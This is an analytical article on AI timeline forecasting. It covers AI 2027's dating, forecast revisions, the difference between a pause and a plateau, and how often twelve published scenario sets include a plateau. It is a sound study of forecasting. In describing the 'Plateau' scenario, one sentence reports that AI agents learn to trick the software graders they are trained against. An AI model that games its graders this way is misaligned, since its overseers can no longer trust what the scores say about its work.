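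The chain of likeliest steps goes wrong by giving all four steps the same length, 8.4 months. In a typical future, one step takes nearly two years, though nobody can predict which one. The longest of the four steps has a median length of about 22 months, and the shortest has a median of about 6.6 months.

The size of the error depends on the steps being independent. If a single unknown made all four steps quick or all four slow, their modes would add up to the true mode of the total, and the chance of arrival by then would be 27% instead of 6%. Real AI milestones probably fall between these two cases. Lifland considers the time until full coding automation highly correlated with the time from there to superintelligence, because early coding automation would be a sign that both stages need less computing power and algorithmic progress.

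Correlation doesn't remove the problem, as Lifland's forecasts from early 2026 show. His medians were 2032 for the automated coder and 2035 for AGI, three years apart, yet his median for the gap between them was only about 1.25 years. He told AXRP that this happens when you add two long-tailed distributions. A writer who placed the automated coder at Lifland's median and then added his median gap would reach AGI in 2033, about two years before his actual median.

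This objection weakens the method of *AI 2027* more than its date. *AI 2027* took its date from Kokotajlo's overall forecast for AGI and fitted the steps to it, rather than adding up separate guesses. The objection applies much more strongly to a writer who has no overall forecast and finds the end date by writing the story. It is safer to choose the final date from the whole distribution first, then divide the time unevenly among the steps, with at least one taking much longer than expected.

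### Rare events

Choosing the most likely event at every point also leaves out shocks. In the interview, Lifland gives the example of a "super crazy thing" that has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome would never include it, because in any given month it probably won't happen. But *AI 2027* covers the 33 months from its publication to the end of 2027, and over that period a 3% monthly chance gives a 63% chance of at least one such event.

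Lifland thinks the team probably included too few such events, even though it was trying to avoid this mistake. Shocks are hard to include because each one is unlikely on its own and therefore easy to criticize, but leaving them all out doesn't make a story more realistic.

A shock can delay AI, as a war that halted chip production would, or bring it forward, as an unexpected algorithm would. Leaving out shocks therefore mainly makes a story too calm, whereas adding up the most likely duration of each step reliably makes its date too early. Both errors come from choosing the most likely option each time, and the remedy is similar. The writer can decide how many surprises a future of that length should contain before deciding what they are.

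### The public argument over the date

Critics of the 2027 date object that a scenario named after a year looks like a prediction for that year to the public, though none of the authors whose medians are on record had a median of 2027 at publication. If 2027 passes uneventfully, the critics expect many people to conclude that AI forecasters are always wrong and to dismiss the dangers in the story along with its date. They argue that a date between 2028 and 2030 would have been closer to the authors' medians and kept the story relevant for longer. Even 2030 would have struck most readers as alarmingly soon, so the warning would have lost little force.

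The defenders reply that a serious risk deserves a warning if it might arrive much sooner than people expect, even if the chance is below 50%. An early date gives that warning, provided the authors state their uncertainty. They also argue that an early story is easier to write and to criticise. The median date is later than the mode because of delays that are each unlikely, and an author who sets the story at the median has to pick one of them and explain it. That is true, but the step calculation also shows that some delay is very likely even though each particular one is not, so a story without any is smoother than the future is likely to be.

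The response to the date gives some support to both sides. Lifland told AXRP that the scenario got about as much attention as his 90th-percentile forecast, and that many readers moved in the right direction by accepting that AGI could come quickly. He also thought the name "AI 2027" helped focus people on timelines more than the team had anticipated. Some readers fixed on 2027 exactly, and others were annoyed to learn that it wasn't the authors' median.

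The press coverage supports the critics more clearly. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project published a correction to articles about a supposed delay in its forecasts. It said that outlets including the *Guardian*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* had implied the authors were confident of an AI milestone in 2027. Several outlets, including the *Independent* and the *Washington Post*, had also compared the old modal year with newer figures of a different kind, such as a median. Some had attributed a forecasting website's default output to Kokotajlo, when it was then based on Lifland's assumptions. The project accepted part of the blame because it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

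Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, a delay of about two and a half years if "2028" means the middle of that year. Anyone who started from the 2027 in the title would have seen a delay of about three and a half years. Comparing a mode with a median therefore exaggerated the change by roughly a year. The median still moved substantially, so a story set in 2028 would also have attracted headlines about delays.

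The authors stated their uncertainty when they published, so they literally met the defenders' condition. These articles suggest that a year in the title reaches more people than a caveat in the text. But the project picked these few articles because they were wrong, so they don't show how most readers understood the story.

### What happened to the forecasts afterwards

The authors' later forecasts partly test both positions, as long as forecasts for different milestones are kept separate. In the table, AGI means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

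| Milestone | Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| AGI | July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| AGI | November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| AGI | January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| AGI | April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| Automated coder | January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| Automated coder | April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
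| Automated coder | August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Both forecasters moved their dates later for nine months and then earlier for seven. Lifland first moved his date later in July 2025, after corrections to the team's model and evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. He moved it to 2035 in November, after early results from a new model.

The reversal in April 2026 came mostly from faster progress in coding. Kokotajlo and colleagues had been tracking METR's "time horizon", the length of task AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

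The August figures assume no deliberate slowdown, so they are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones. Lifland and colleagues had not previously been clear about whether they allowed for government intervention, and some of them had explicitly assumed none. Part of the shift between April and August may therefore come from a change in the question they were answering.

These swings are small compared with those in the longer record. The project estimates that Kokotajlo's AGI median was about 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020, although it inferred both dates from the probability he gave to AGI arriving by 2040. Lifland's median went from 2060 in 2021 to 2050 in 2022, 2038 in January 2024 and 2032 by the end of that year. A detailed story takes a year or more to write, and a forecaster's median can easily move by several years in that time. If the team had used Lifland's median from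 when he wrote the first version, the story would have put AGI in 2038.

The team has also checked the story against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the story's pace, while most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule. In the story, AI goes from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the pace, the same sequence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which would push the dates later, before accounting for any speed-up from AI doing the research.

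The estimate rose to about 75% in July and to between 70% and 90% in August. Some predictions for mid-2026 had clearly failed by then. In the story, the Chinese government consolidates the country's AI projects, but this had apparently not happened. The biggest error was about how prominent AI would be in public opinion. AI's contribution to the speed of AI research was also well behind the story's schedule.

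The last of these changed abruptly in November 2026, when METR published its estimates for Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculated that the report implied AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put AI's contribution five months ahead of the story. The scenario had looked too fast in February, but it now looked slightly too slow on this important measure.

On this record, 2027 was a reasonable date for a warning. The defenders' argument requires only that the date be plausible, and in November the authors forecast about even odds that AI outperforming top experts would arrive by the end of that year. Their forecasts can't independently confirm their own story, but people who disagree with them also give the date some support. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and warns against treating superintelligence that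 year as the baseline. Todd found that AI company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic over the previous eighteen months, and that what they predicted within six months generally took six to eighteen. Tadepalli still thinks superintelligence in 2027 is unlikely.

The critics' central prediction has not been tested, because 2027 has not happened yet. If the year passes without an intelligence explosion, the authors may well lose credibility, even though a date at the 20th percentile should turn out too early four times in five. An intelligence explosion in 2027 would not prove that the mode was the right statistic either, because the date could have been right by luck.

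Later forecasts don't support the critics' alternative of using the median either. A team that used Kokotajlo's January 2026 median would have set AGI at the end of 2030, but within eleven months he thought AI would more likely than not outperform human experts before 2029. The median is still the better default for a single story meant for planning, because it is equally likely to be too early or too late. An author writing a warning can defend an earlier date, but should give its percentile beside the year in the title or first lines, so that journalists who read no further will see it.

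## Is late arrival the same branch as a lasting plateau?

A scenario labelled "slow" can describe any of four futures. AI may keep improving, but at a lower rate. It may stop improving for some years and start again after a breakthrough. It may reach a technical ceiling and stay there. Or governments may hold it back even though companies know how to go further. Only the lasting ceiling is a plateau in the full sense, because in the other three futures advanced AI is still to come.

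| Future | In 2030 | After 2030 | Policy it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower progress | AI is better than today's, but less so than past trends implied | Improvement continues | Prepare, with more time |
| Pause, then breakthrough | AI has hardly changed for some years | Rapid progress resumes at an unknown date | Keep preparing and watch for a restart |
| Lasting ceiling | AI has hardly changed for some years | No further large gains | Adapt to a stable technology |
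| Deliberate delay | An agreement caps what companies may build | The cap rises, or the agreement collapses | Enforce the cap and use the time for safety research |

Slower progress and a stall can look alike for a while but lead to very different outcomes. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) includes a scenario for each. It estimates that AI's time horizon on software tasks, at 50% reliability, will be four hours in mid-2030 in "Progress Stalls" and two days in "Progress Slows", where doublings in task length take 30% longer.

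If that means each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, AI goes from two hours in October 2025, with an initial doubling time of seven months, to about 52 hours in mid-2030, which matches the two days. By mid-2040 it reaches almost 600 hours, or about fifteen weeks of full-time work, whereas in a lasting stall it would still be at four hours.

### Why a set that ends in 2030 can't separate a pause from a ceiling

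A temporary pause in AI progress and a lasting plateau produce the same events until the pause ends. If progress stops in 2027 and the scenario ends in 2030, the three years without progress fit both.

People living through those years also learn very little about whether they are in a pause or at a ceiling. Suppose a government thinks in 2027 that the two are equally likely, and that a pause has a 10% chance of ending in any given year. Three years without a breakthrough are certain under a ceiling and 73% likely under a pause, so by 2030 the probability of a ceiling has risen only from 50% to 58%. It reaches 74% after ten such years and 89% after twenty. In 2030 the government would still face a 17% chance of a breakthrough within the next five years. The 10% is invented, and a higher figure would make the lack of a breakthrough more informative. At 30% a year, three years without one would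 raise the probability of a ceiling to 74%.

Late arrival and a lasting plateau call for different policies well before anyone can tell them apart. In a lasting plateau, a government can write detailed technical rules without expecting them to be obsolete in a year, retrain workers for jobs that will still exist, and close the office that monitors new models. The same decisions would leave it unprepared if progress resumed. Cheap precautions, such as keeping a few people who can test new models, are therefore worth continuing through several years of little progress, though expensive ones become harder to justify as the years go by.

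Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that their trajectories could occur on other timescales. For example, AI could advance rapidly through 2027 and then plateau. Some of the experts they consulted expected fairly slow progress to 2030 but thought AI would reach the level of the fastest scenario, "Progress Accelerates", in later decades. Others doubted that AI would match human abilities even over decades. Two experts could therefore choose the same scenario for 2030 and still disagree about 2050.

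### The OECD's "Progress Stalls"

In this scenario, the most advanced AI stops improving soon after 2025, and the best systems of mid-2030 closely resemble those of 2025, though they are easier to use and more people use them. They quickly complete short, well-defined tasks, but they still make up facts, lose track of long tasks and need people to supply context and check results. On the OECD's nine capability scales, where 5 is roughly human level, every score stays at 2 or 3.

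In this scenario, Hobbs and colleagues assumed that the length of task AI can handle would double once from its level at the time of writing and then stop. That gives task lengths of one day for PhD-level science questions, three hours for hard mathematics and only three minutes for operating a computer to achieve a specific goal.

This could happen if larger models and more training in step-by-step reasoning stop yielding gains, if companies run into limits on computing power or data, or if investors pull out. In each of these cases, no new idea as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrives in time to help. Public caution could also lead to this result, as could government policy that stops development deliberately or by accident.

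A single branch therefore covers a technical ceiling, a financial slump and a ban, which would end in different ways or not at all. Hobbs and colleagues compare it to passenger aircraft, which became much faster between 1930 and 1960, then levelled off at about 500 knots because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound. This comparison fits only the technical ceiling. An industry short of money faces no such barrier and can resume progress when funding returns.

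The scenario has two variants, which differ in what AI can do at the plateau but not in how long the plateau lasts. In "AI as a Narrow Tool", AI gets better at solving problems in fields such as coding and mathematics, but the skill doesn't carry over to much else. In "Simple AI Agents", it gets better at monitoring its own reasoning and can reliably carry out simple computer tasks for its users.

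Hobbs and colleagues were not especially confident in the stall. They thought some useful algorithmic advances were likely by 2030 and that further scaling would probably bring at least small gains. Their experts expected performance matching "Progress Slows" and "Progress Continues", although some found a halt plausible. The paper assigns no probabilities and concludes that the evidence up to October 2025 was insufficient to discount any of the four scenarios. This is a weak endorsement, since branches with a 3% and a 30% chance could both pass that test.

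### Two futures in one "Plateau"

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), published by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, describes a plateau in more detail. It contains five scenarios, each with two endings, and uses information up to April 2025.

The first scenario, "The Plateau", begins with a data wall. AI companies have used up the high-quality text on the internet, and artificial substitutes prove costly and ineffective. Companies instead train AI agents on tasks that software can grade, but the agents often learn to trick the grader, and each new field needs its own grader. Meanwhile, a trade war makes American data centres more expensive, a recession looms and investors lose interest. Data centres already under construction still allow training runs more than 100 times the size of GPT-4's in 2026, but by the end of that year progress has largely levelled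 off. In early 2027 the leading company, the fictional FrontierAI, starts a last training run with five times more computing power than any public model has used.

The endings differ in whether the run works. In "A Bright Winter", the run brings only modest gains. AI shares collapse and many start-ups fail, but existing technology keeps spreading, and by 2029 most people regard AI as an ordinary tool. In "Decentralised Mayhem", the run succeeds, and AI can work reliably for much longer. Policymakers treat the breakthrough as an isolated success. Four months later a rival releases a comparable model that anyone can download, and by December 2027 a group of researchers has removed its safeguards. Automated hacking then overwhelms small companies and local governments.

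"Decentralised Mayhem" depicts a pause followed by a breakthrough, although it is labelled "Plateau". It also illustrates what can happen when governments mistake a pause for a permanent limit. "A Bright Winter" comes closer to a lasting plateau, but it stops in early 2029, after investors have started to regain confidence. Progress in this ending stalls in 2028 because nobody trains new large models, according to the think tank's notes on its method, but somebody could start again in 2030.

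The ambiguity comes from the method described in those notes. The Centre for Future Generations reduced 25 factors to nine yes-or-no questions, considered the 512 possible combinations of answers, discarded the implausible or irrelevant ones and grouped the rest. One question was whether AI could speed up AI research at least threefold. A yes-or-no answer doesn't record a date, so "not by 2029" and "never" both become "no". The 16 factors the team left out included the data wall and a global recession. It wrote that a data wall would probably prevent automated AI research, whereas a recession would make it less likely "this decade". A "no" could therefore reflect either a lasting limit or a delay.

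The think tank did not assign probabilities either. It did estimate computing power. The largest training runs in "The Plateau" still grow by a factor of 2.5 a year at first, compared with 3.5 in the think tank's fastest scenario. Anyone who found a better method after several years of flat progress would therefore have far more hardware to use it on, so progress could resume abruptly.

### *AI 2040* and delay by treaty

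In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, superintelligence arrives late because governments choose to delay it. The United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and it arrives in 2040. According to the project's announcement, it would have arrived in 2030 without their intervention. The scenario is a recommendation, called "Plan A". The team doesn't expect governments to follow it, but predicts what would happen if they did. Thomas Larsen, one of the authors, told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

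Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains the mechanism in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments trace about 98.5% of existing AI chips and move them into data centres that both can inspect. In the early 2030s they raise the limit on AI capability in steps, at the same time and by the same amount. In the mid-2030s they pause capability at roughly the level of the best human experts. Vast numbers of these AIs then work on alignment, which means making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend.

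The delay therefore applies much more to superintelligence than to AGI. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, report that the economy in *AI 2040* is growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33 and that only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37. A set of scenarios that used *AI 2040* as its slow branch would depict a decade of faster change than any in history.

A delay of this kind is also unlikely to last indefinitely. Alexander expects an agreement that achieves nothing for fifty years to collapse, as arms control treaties have. The hidden 1.5% of chips could support a secret project, which the AI Futures Project calculates would take more than a decade to become dangerous. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so a small hidden computer may eventually do what now requires a data centre the size of a city. Waiting also prolongs exposure to other dangers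 that AI could reduce, such as engineered pandemics. Alexander concludes that the delay can last decades but not centuries. Plan A permits the pause to continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved, but these pressures would still apply.

If the agreement collapsed, progress would probably restart at a faster pace than when it stopped. Kokotajlo said in the interview that companies would resume the race with perhaps ten or even a hundred times more computing power than they would otherwise have had. Plan A therefore requires that, if the agreement breaks down, countries destroy the data centres built since it was made. If a technical ceiling caused the plateau instead, extra hardware would be fairly harmless until someone discovered how to use it.

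People promoting Plan A put the chance of it, or something like it, at 5–20%. Scenario authors can use this estimate only as a starting point for the probability of a deliberate slowdown, because it comes from the plan's advocates and because governments could slow AI in less ambitious ways.

*AI 2040* can't also serve as a plateau branch. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten wrote that they would feel better about the plan if its authors had worried more about a world in which AI self-improvement stalls or slows. In that world, strict limits on AI development would delay useful inventions and prevent little harm. Alexander accepts that the case for the plan assumes no such slowdown. If AI is only on course to produce a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, he writes, then "I'm wrong about everything".

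### Which causes bring a delay, and which a ceiling?

The six causes usually proposed for a stall differ in what it would take to remove them. A cause delays progress if money, construction or a political decision would be enough to remove it. If removing it requires a discovery that nobody knows how to make, the cause sets a ceiling, at least for current methods.

| Cause | Delay or ceiling | What would end it |
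|---|---|---|
| Money | Delay | Investors return, or costs fall |
| Energy | Delay | New power stations and grid connections |
| Compute | Delay, unless each gain needs vastly more of it | More chip factories, or more efficient algorithms |
| Data | Ceiling for methods that depend on human text | Good artificial data, or AI that learns from fewer examples |
| Architecture | Ceiling for the current design | A new design |
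| Regulation | Delay while governments enforce it | Repeal, evasion or the collapse of an agreement |

Energy and compute mostly limit the speed of progress. Estimates cited by Hobbs and colleagues suggest that by 2030 companies could carry out training runs 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's, and that power supply would begin to slow further growth around then. The computing power used to train leading models has more than quadrupled each year. A 10,000-fold increase takes under seven years if computing power quadruples each year, but about 27 years if it grows by 40% a year. If the next major advance needed such an increase, anyone who watched for only five years might mistake the delay for a plateau.

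Compute starts to act as a ceiling when each improvement costs far more than the last. The cost of the compute used to train leading models grew by a factor of 2.8 a year between 2015 and 2024. If that continued for another decade, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $3 trillion. Spending can't grow that fast for long, so if progress depended on it, progress could end before reaching any physical limit. Similarly, faster passenger flight became impractical while it was still physically possible.

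Better algorithms could keep AI advancing through an investment slump, though more slowly. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Ten more years at that rate would make a fixed budget go about 33,000 times further. The argument is weaker than this figure suggests, because researchers may need ever larger experiments to find better algorithms. Hobbs and colleagues consider it uncertain how much algorithmic progress depends on such experiments.

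Data and architecture are the best candidates for a real ceiling, but running out of human text stops only the methods that need more of it, and a flawed architecture stops only the AI built on it. A lasting plateau therefore requires that current methods stop yielding progress and that nobody finds a replacement within the period the scenario covers. Evidence that current methods are failing, such as disappointing results from a larger model, does little to show whether someone will find a replacement.

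Regulation is the only cause in the table that someone has to keep applying. A permanent ban is possible, but it would have to last through changes of government in several countries, even as breaking it gets steadily cheaper.

### The best case for a ceiling, and the evidence from 2026

The strongest current argument for a ceiling is based on data inefficiency, which means that AI needs far more examples than people do to learn the same thing. Companies have worked around this by training AI on problems whose answers a computer can check, which supply almost unlimited practice. Such problems are plentiful in mathematics and programming, but most other work has fewer examples, slower feedback and no automatic way to tell a good result from a bad one. Hobbs and colleagues report that gains from this kind of training appear to generalise less well than those from training on large bodies of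 text. When they wrote, AI also still lacked a human-like ability to keep learning on the job. On this argument, AI could become superb at mathematics and code and then stall in everything else, much as in the "Narrow Tool" variant.

Kokotajlo also considers data inefficiency the strongest remaining barrier, but he thinks it matters less for AI research, where companies can generate huge amounts of data. Automated researchers might then discover how to make AI learn from fewer examples, which would remove the barrier everywhere else. They might first need to collect data from the rest of the economy, though, which is close to Tadepalli's doubt.

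AI progress has not stalled so far in 2026. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey on 20 April, the longest software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time took people 1.5 hours. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which managed tasks of 3.1 hours. The median expert in the survey had expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year.

This result almost certainly means that AI has passed the four-hour limit in "Progress Stalls", three months after the OECD published the scenario. The limit applies to tasks that AI completes half the time, and any model can complete longer tasks at that standard than at 80%. Recent evidence also counts against "The Plateau", in which progress levels off by late 2026. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was advancing at about twice its historical rate.

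Kokotajlo adds that people have often claimed deep learning was about to hit a wall, and that every barrier they named was overcome within a couple of years. That record is a good reason to distrust the next confident claim of a wall, but it can't rule out a plateau, which would take only one lasting barrier.

The evidence from 2026 is strongest in software and AI research, where AI should succeed if the argument from data inefficiency is right. It therefore counts more against the idea that AI stopped improving in 2025 than against the idea that AI will stall outside fields with checkable answers. It also means that any future plateau would begin at a higher level. In July 2026, Kokotajlo argued that even if AI stayed at its current abilities, it would transform society over 20 years about as much as the internet did. If so, "adapting to a stable technology" would still involve a great deal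 of change. An author writing a plateau branch now should start from present capabilities and let AI keep spreading through the economy.

### How surveys count "never"

A scenario author might look to surveys for the probability of the plateau, but a question's wording can obscure it. In an informal poll at a 2011 conference, reported in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) asked for the years by which human-level machine intelligence would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, and invited people to answer "never". Two of the 35 responses implied that human-level machine intelligence was impossible.

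This format records doubt about arrival only if it exceeds 10%. A person who gives non-arrival an 8% chance can name a year for all three dates, so the 8% doesn't appear in the results. The question also told people to assume that no global catastrophe would halt progress, which ruled out one possible cause of non-arrival.

Questions that assume AGI will arrive hide disagreement about whether it will. Suppose one forecaster is certain that AGI will come and has a median of 2040. Another gives it only a 40% chance of ever coming, but would also expect it around 2040 if it did. Both would answer 2040 to a question that assumes arrival. Without that assumption, the second forecaster has no median date, because their probability of arrival never reaches 50%.

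The Forecasting Research Institute avoided this by asking separately whether AGI would come this century, but the answer helps only if people quote it alongside the median date.

Even the 20% chance that the median expert gave to no AGI by 2100 is not the probability of a plateau. It includes futures where AGI arrives after 2100, where AI is permanently banned, or where a catastrophe ends AI research, and it excludes long plateaus that end early enough for AGI to arrive by 2100. For example, if AI stopped improving in 2028 and a breakthrough in 2055 led to AGI in 2060, that future would count toward the other 80%, even though a government would have had 27 years of stable technology.

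The institute also asked its panel which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040, which is closer to what a scenario author needs. A more useful survey would start by asking how likely AI is to go ten years without much improvement, beginning before 2035, rather than when AGI will arrive. It would then ask what would most probably cause the stall, and how likely progress would be to resume in the ten years after it. The answers would give separate probabilities for a pause, a ceiling and a deliberate delay.

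## Which branches have published scenario sets included, and how often is the plateau missing?

Twelve sets of AI scenarios from 2017 to 2026 contain 65 branches between them. Half of the sets have a branch in which human-level AI, or fully automated AI research, arrives within about five years of publication. Two have a branch in which it takes more than 15 years. Three include a plateau, and only one of those plateaus seems to last a decade or more.

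These counts are this reference's own, and the sample is not random. It favours English-language sets that other writers cite, and every publisher in it is based in Europe or North America. Each set accounts for about 8 percentage points, so adding a few could change the shares noticeably.

### What counts as a set, and as a plateau

A set counts if it offers at least two alternative futures, describes each in enough detail to show how far technology has advanced, and treats AI or automation as a main reason they differ. Survey options don't count, nor do scenarios that organisers prepared as workshop material. A work that follows one timeline to a final fork, as *AI 2027* does, goes in a separate list of single stories.

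Arrival dates are for human-level AI or fully automated AI research, and the time until arrival is counted from publication. In a slowdown branch, AI keeps improving, but only gradually or more slowly than before. In a plateau branch, capabilities nearly stop rising and stay flat until the scenario ends, for some reason other than a deliberate halt or a catastrophe.

These rules exclude several well-known exercises. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reprints the OECD's four scenarios, so counting both would count one plateau twice. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes futures that about 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives discussed at a workshop in Ottawa in March 2025. The forecasting platform Metaculus and the AI safety organisation FLI wrote four scenarios for 2030 as the starting point for a forecasting workshop. The IMF's *Global Economic and Financial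 Implications of AI* reports on a December 2025 planning exercise whose scenarios concern how widely people and firms use AI.

It is less clear whether to include an October 2024 conference in Boston. Its organisers gave 30 economists, policy specialists and forecasters three levels of AI capability for 2030. At the lowest, AI is a more powerful version of 2024's language models, with similar structural limitations. That is a slowdown, so including the conference would change the plateau count from three in twelve to three in thirteen.

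The online catalogue *60+ Possible Futures* contains several worlds without AGI, including one where building it proves theoretically impossible and another where aliens melt every computer. Its entries are only a few lines long, too short to count as worked-out branches, but they show that people can easily think of futures without AGI when they only have to write a paragraph about each.

### The sets before 2025

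The three earliest sets have no plateau. In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) sketches twelve futures for the next 10,000 years. Most concern whether and how people and superintelligent machines might live together. In three, nobody builds superintelligence, because a surveillance state suppresses the research, society returns to older technology, or humanity destroys itself first. None of the twelve depicts researchers who keep trying to build it and fail.

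The World Economic Forum built *Eight Futures of Work* (2018) from two possible answers to each of three questions: how fast technology changes, how fast workers learn new skills, and how freely workers move between places. The slower answer for technology was "steady" change, so technology keeps advancing in all eight futures.

*Work/Technology 2050* (2019) came from the Millennium Project, a futures research network. In one of its three scenarios, AGI takes governments by surprise and unemployment explodes in the 2030s. In another, governments see AGI coming and phase in a basic income. The third is a mixture, with uneven adoption of new technology. The 2030s were 11 to 20 years away in 2019, which straddles the boundary between medium and long timelines. The table below lists the set as medium.

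The economist Anton Korinek wrote three scenarios in *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (2023), an article for the IMF. In "business as usual", AI automates some cognitive tasks, but workers move into new jobs that are more productive on average. In the baseline scenario, AGI arrives within 20 years, and in the fastest it takes five. Korinek's slides for the Joint Vienna Institute, *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), changed the fastest scenario to "within 3–5 years" and gave each of the three more than a 10% chance. Scenario sets rarely include such a threshold, which is more informative than the word "plausible", but three scenarios could each exceed 10% and together cover barely a third of the probability.

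Korinek's "business as usual" scenario is hard to classify. AI advances, so the scenario isn't a plateau, but he compares the effect to that of the internet boom, which is modest next to AGI's. The table counts the scenario as a slowdown.

*Five Worlds of AI* (2023), by the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak, has the clearest plateau of the early sets. In "AI-Fizzle", progress stalls fairly soon. AI still matters, but it disappoints people in roughly the way nuclear power did, with much of its early promise unrealised decades later. The cause could be technical, such as costs that rise too steeply as performance improves, and Aaronson and Barak also ask whether politics could produce the same result. In the other four worlds AI keeps advancing. Civilisation remains recognisable in two of them and doesn't in the other two, and each pair has one good outcome and one bad. The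 set gives no dates, so it can't help anyone choose between a 2030 timeline and a 2050 one.

### The sets of 2025 and 2026

In 2025, RAND, an American policy research organisation, published eight futures in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues). Each future combines one of two degrees of centralisation, with AGI developed by one actor or by many, and one of four outcomes: the United States gains power, its adversaries gain power, both lose power, or development stops.

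Development stops in two of the eight futures. In "Mushroom Cloud Computing", war stops it while one actor is in the lead. In "The Corked Bottle", several actors are racing, and the world halts their work after a large-scale AI malfunction, according to RAND's announcement as reposted by geopolitic.ro (2025). Neither is a technical plateau. Pavel and colleagues ruled one out by assuming from the start that AGI is possible and will be transformative. They also looked for high-impact futures rather than probable ones. They tested their drafts in 26 interviews, mostly with AI experts, and acknowledge that the scenarios may share the interviewees' blind spots. They quote the economist Thomas Schelling on planners' tendency to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". That warning doesn't apply to a plateau, because a world where AI stays much as it is would be fairly familiar.

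The World Economic Forum published another set, *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy*, in January 2026. Its article *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs* explains that the set pairs fast or gradual AI progress with a workforce that is either ready for it or not. AI still progresses visibly in one of the two gradual futures, despite its title, "Stalled Progress". The technology is far from transformative, and employers use it cautiously because they lack skilled staff and want quick returns. The hoped-for prosperity doesn't arrive. In the other gradual future, "Co-Pilot Economy", an AI bubble bursts, but workers have the right skills and most industries improve step by step. The two futures have similar technology and differ mainly in how well people can use it.

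Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) comes closest to a pure date-based set. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses full automation of AI research as the milestone in every scenario and dates it to the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

In the 2027 case, the world looks much as it does now, and one of today's leading American companies almost certainly automates research first. In the 2035 case, AI at the level of early 2026 has had a decade to spread, China might be ahead, and progress has either slowed or gone through a brief "AI winter", when funding and advances dry up. In the 2045 case, the United States and China are about equally likely to lead, and the step from automated research to much stronger AI probably takes longer. Forethought doesn't give probabilities for these cases and includes no case in which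 automation never happens.

The remaining four sets all end around 2030. One is from the OECD, one is from the Centre for Future Generations, and two are from the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science). GO-Science developed the scenarios for its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* in 2023, published the report in 2025, and replaced it with *AI Scenarios 2030* in June 2026.

| Set | Year | Horizon | Branches | Short | Medium | Long | Slowdown | Plateau |
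|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | 2017 | 10,000 years | 12 | Undated | Undated | Undated | No | No, but three with no superintelligence |
| World Economic Forum, *Eight Futures* | 2018 | 2030 | 8 | No | No | No | No | No |
| Millennium Project | 2019 | 2050 | 3 | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Korinek, for the IMF | 2023 | About 20 years | 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Aaronson and Barak | 2023 | None | 5 | Undated | Undated | Undated | No | Yes |
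| GO-Science, first edition | 2025 | 2030 | 5 | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Pavel and colleagues, RAND | 2025 | None | 8 | Undated | Undated | Undated | No | No, but two halts |
| Centre for Future Generations | 2025 | 2029 | 5 | Yes | No | No | No | In one of two endings |
| World Economic Forum, *Four Futures* | 2026 | 2030 | 4 | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Forethought | 2026 | 2045 | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
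| Hobbs and colleagues, OECD | 2026 | 2030 | 4 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| GO-Science, second edition | 2026 | 2030 | 5 | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |

A "No" in all three arrival columns means that no branch reaches the milestone. This is true of both World Economic Forum sets, which describe what AI does to jobs but not whether it ever matches people in all areas.

### How often the plateau is missing

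Nine of the twelve sets (75%) have no plateau. Five of those nine (42% of all twelve) have a slowdown instead. The other four have neither, though two of them include futures in which people halt AI development or a disaster ends it.

The result depends heavily on how strict the definition is.

| What counts as a plateau | Sets | Share of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| AI stays flat for about a decade or more | 1 | 8% |
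| AI stays flat to the horizon in every ending of the branch | 2 | 17% |
| AI stays flat to the horizon in at least one ending | 3 | 25% |
| As above, or people or a disaster stop AI development | 5 | 42% |

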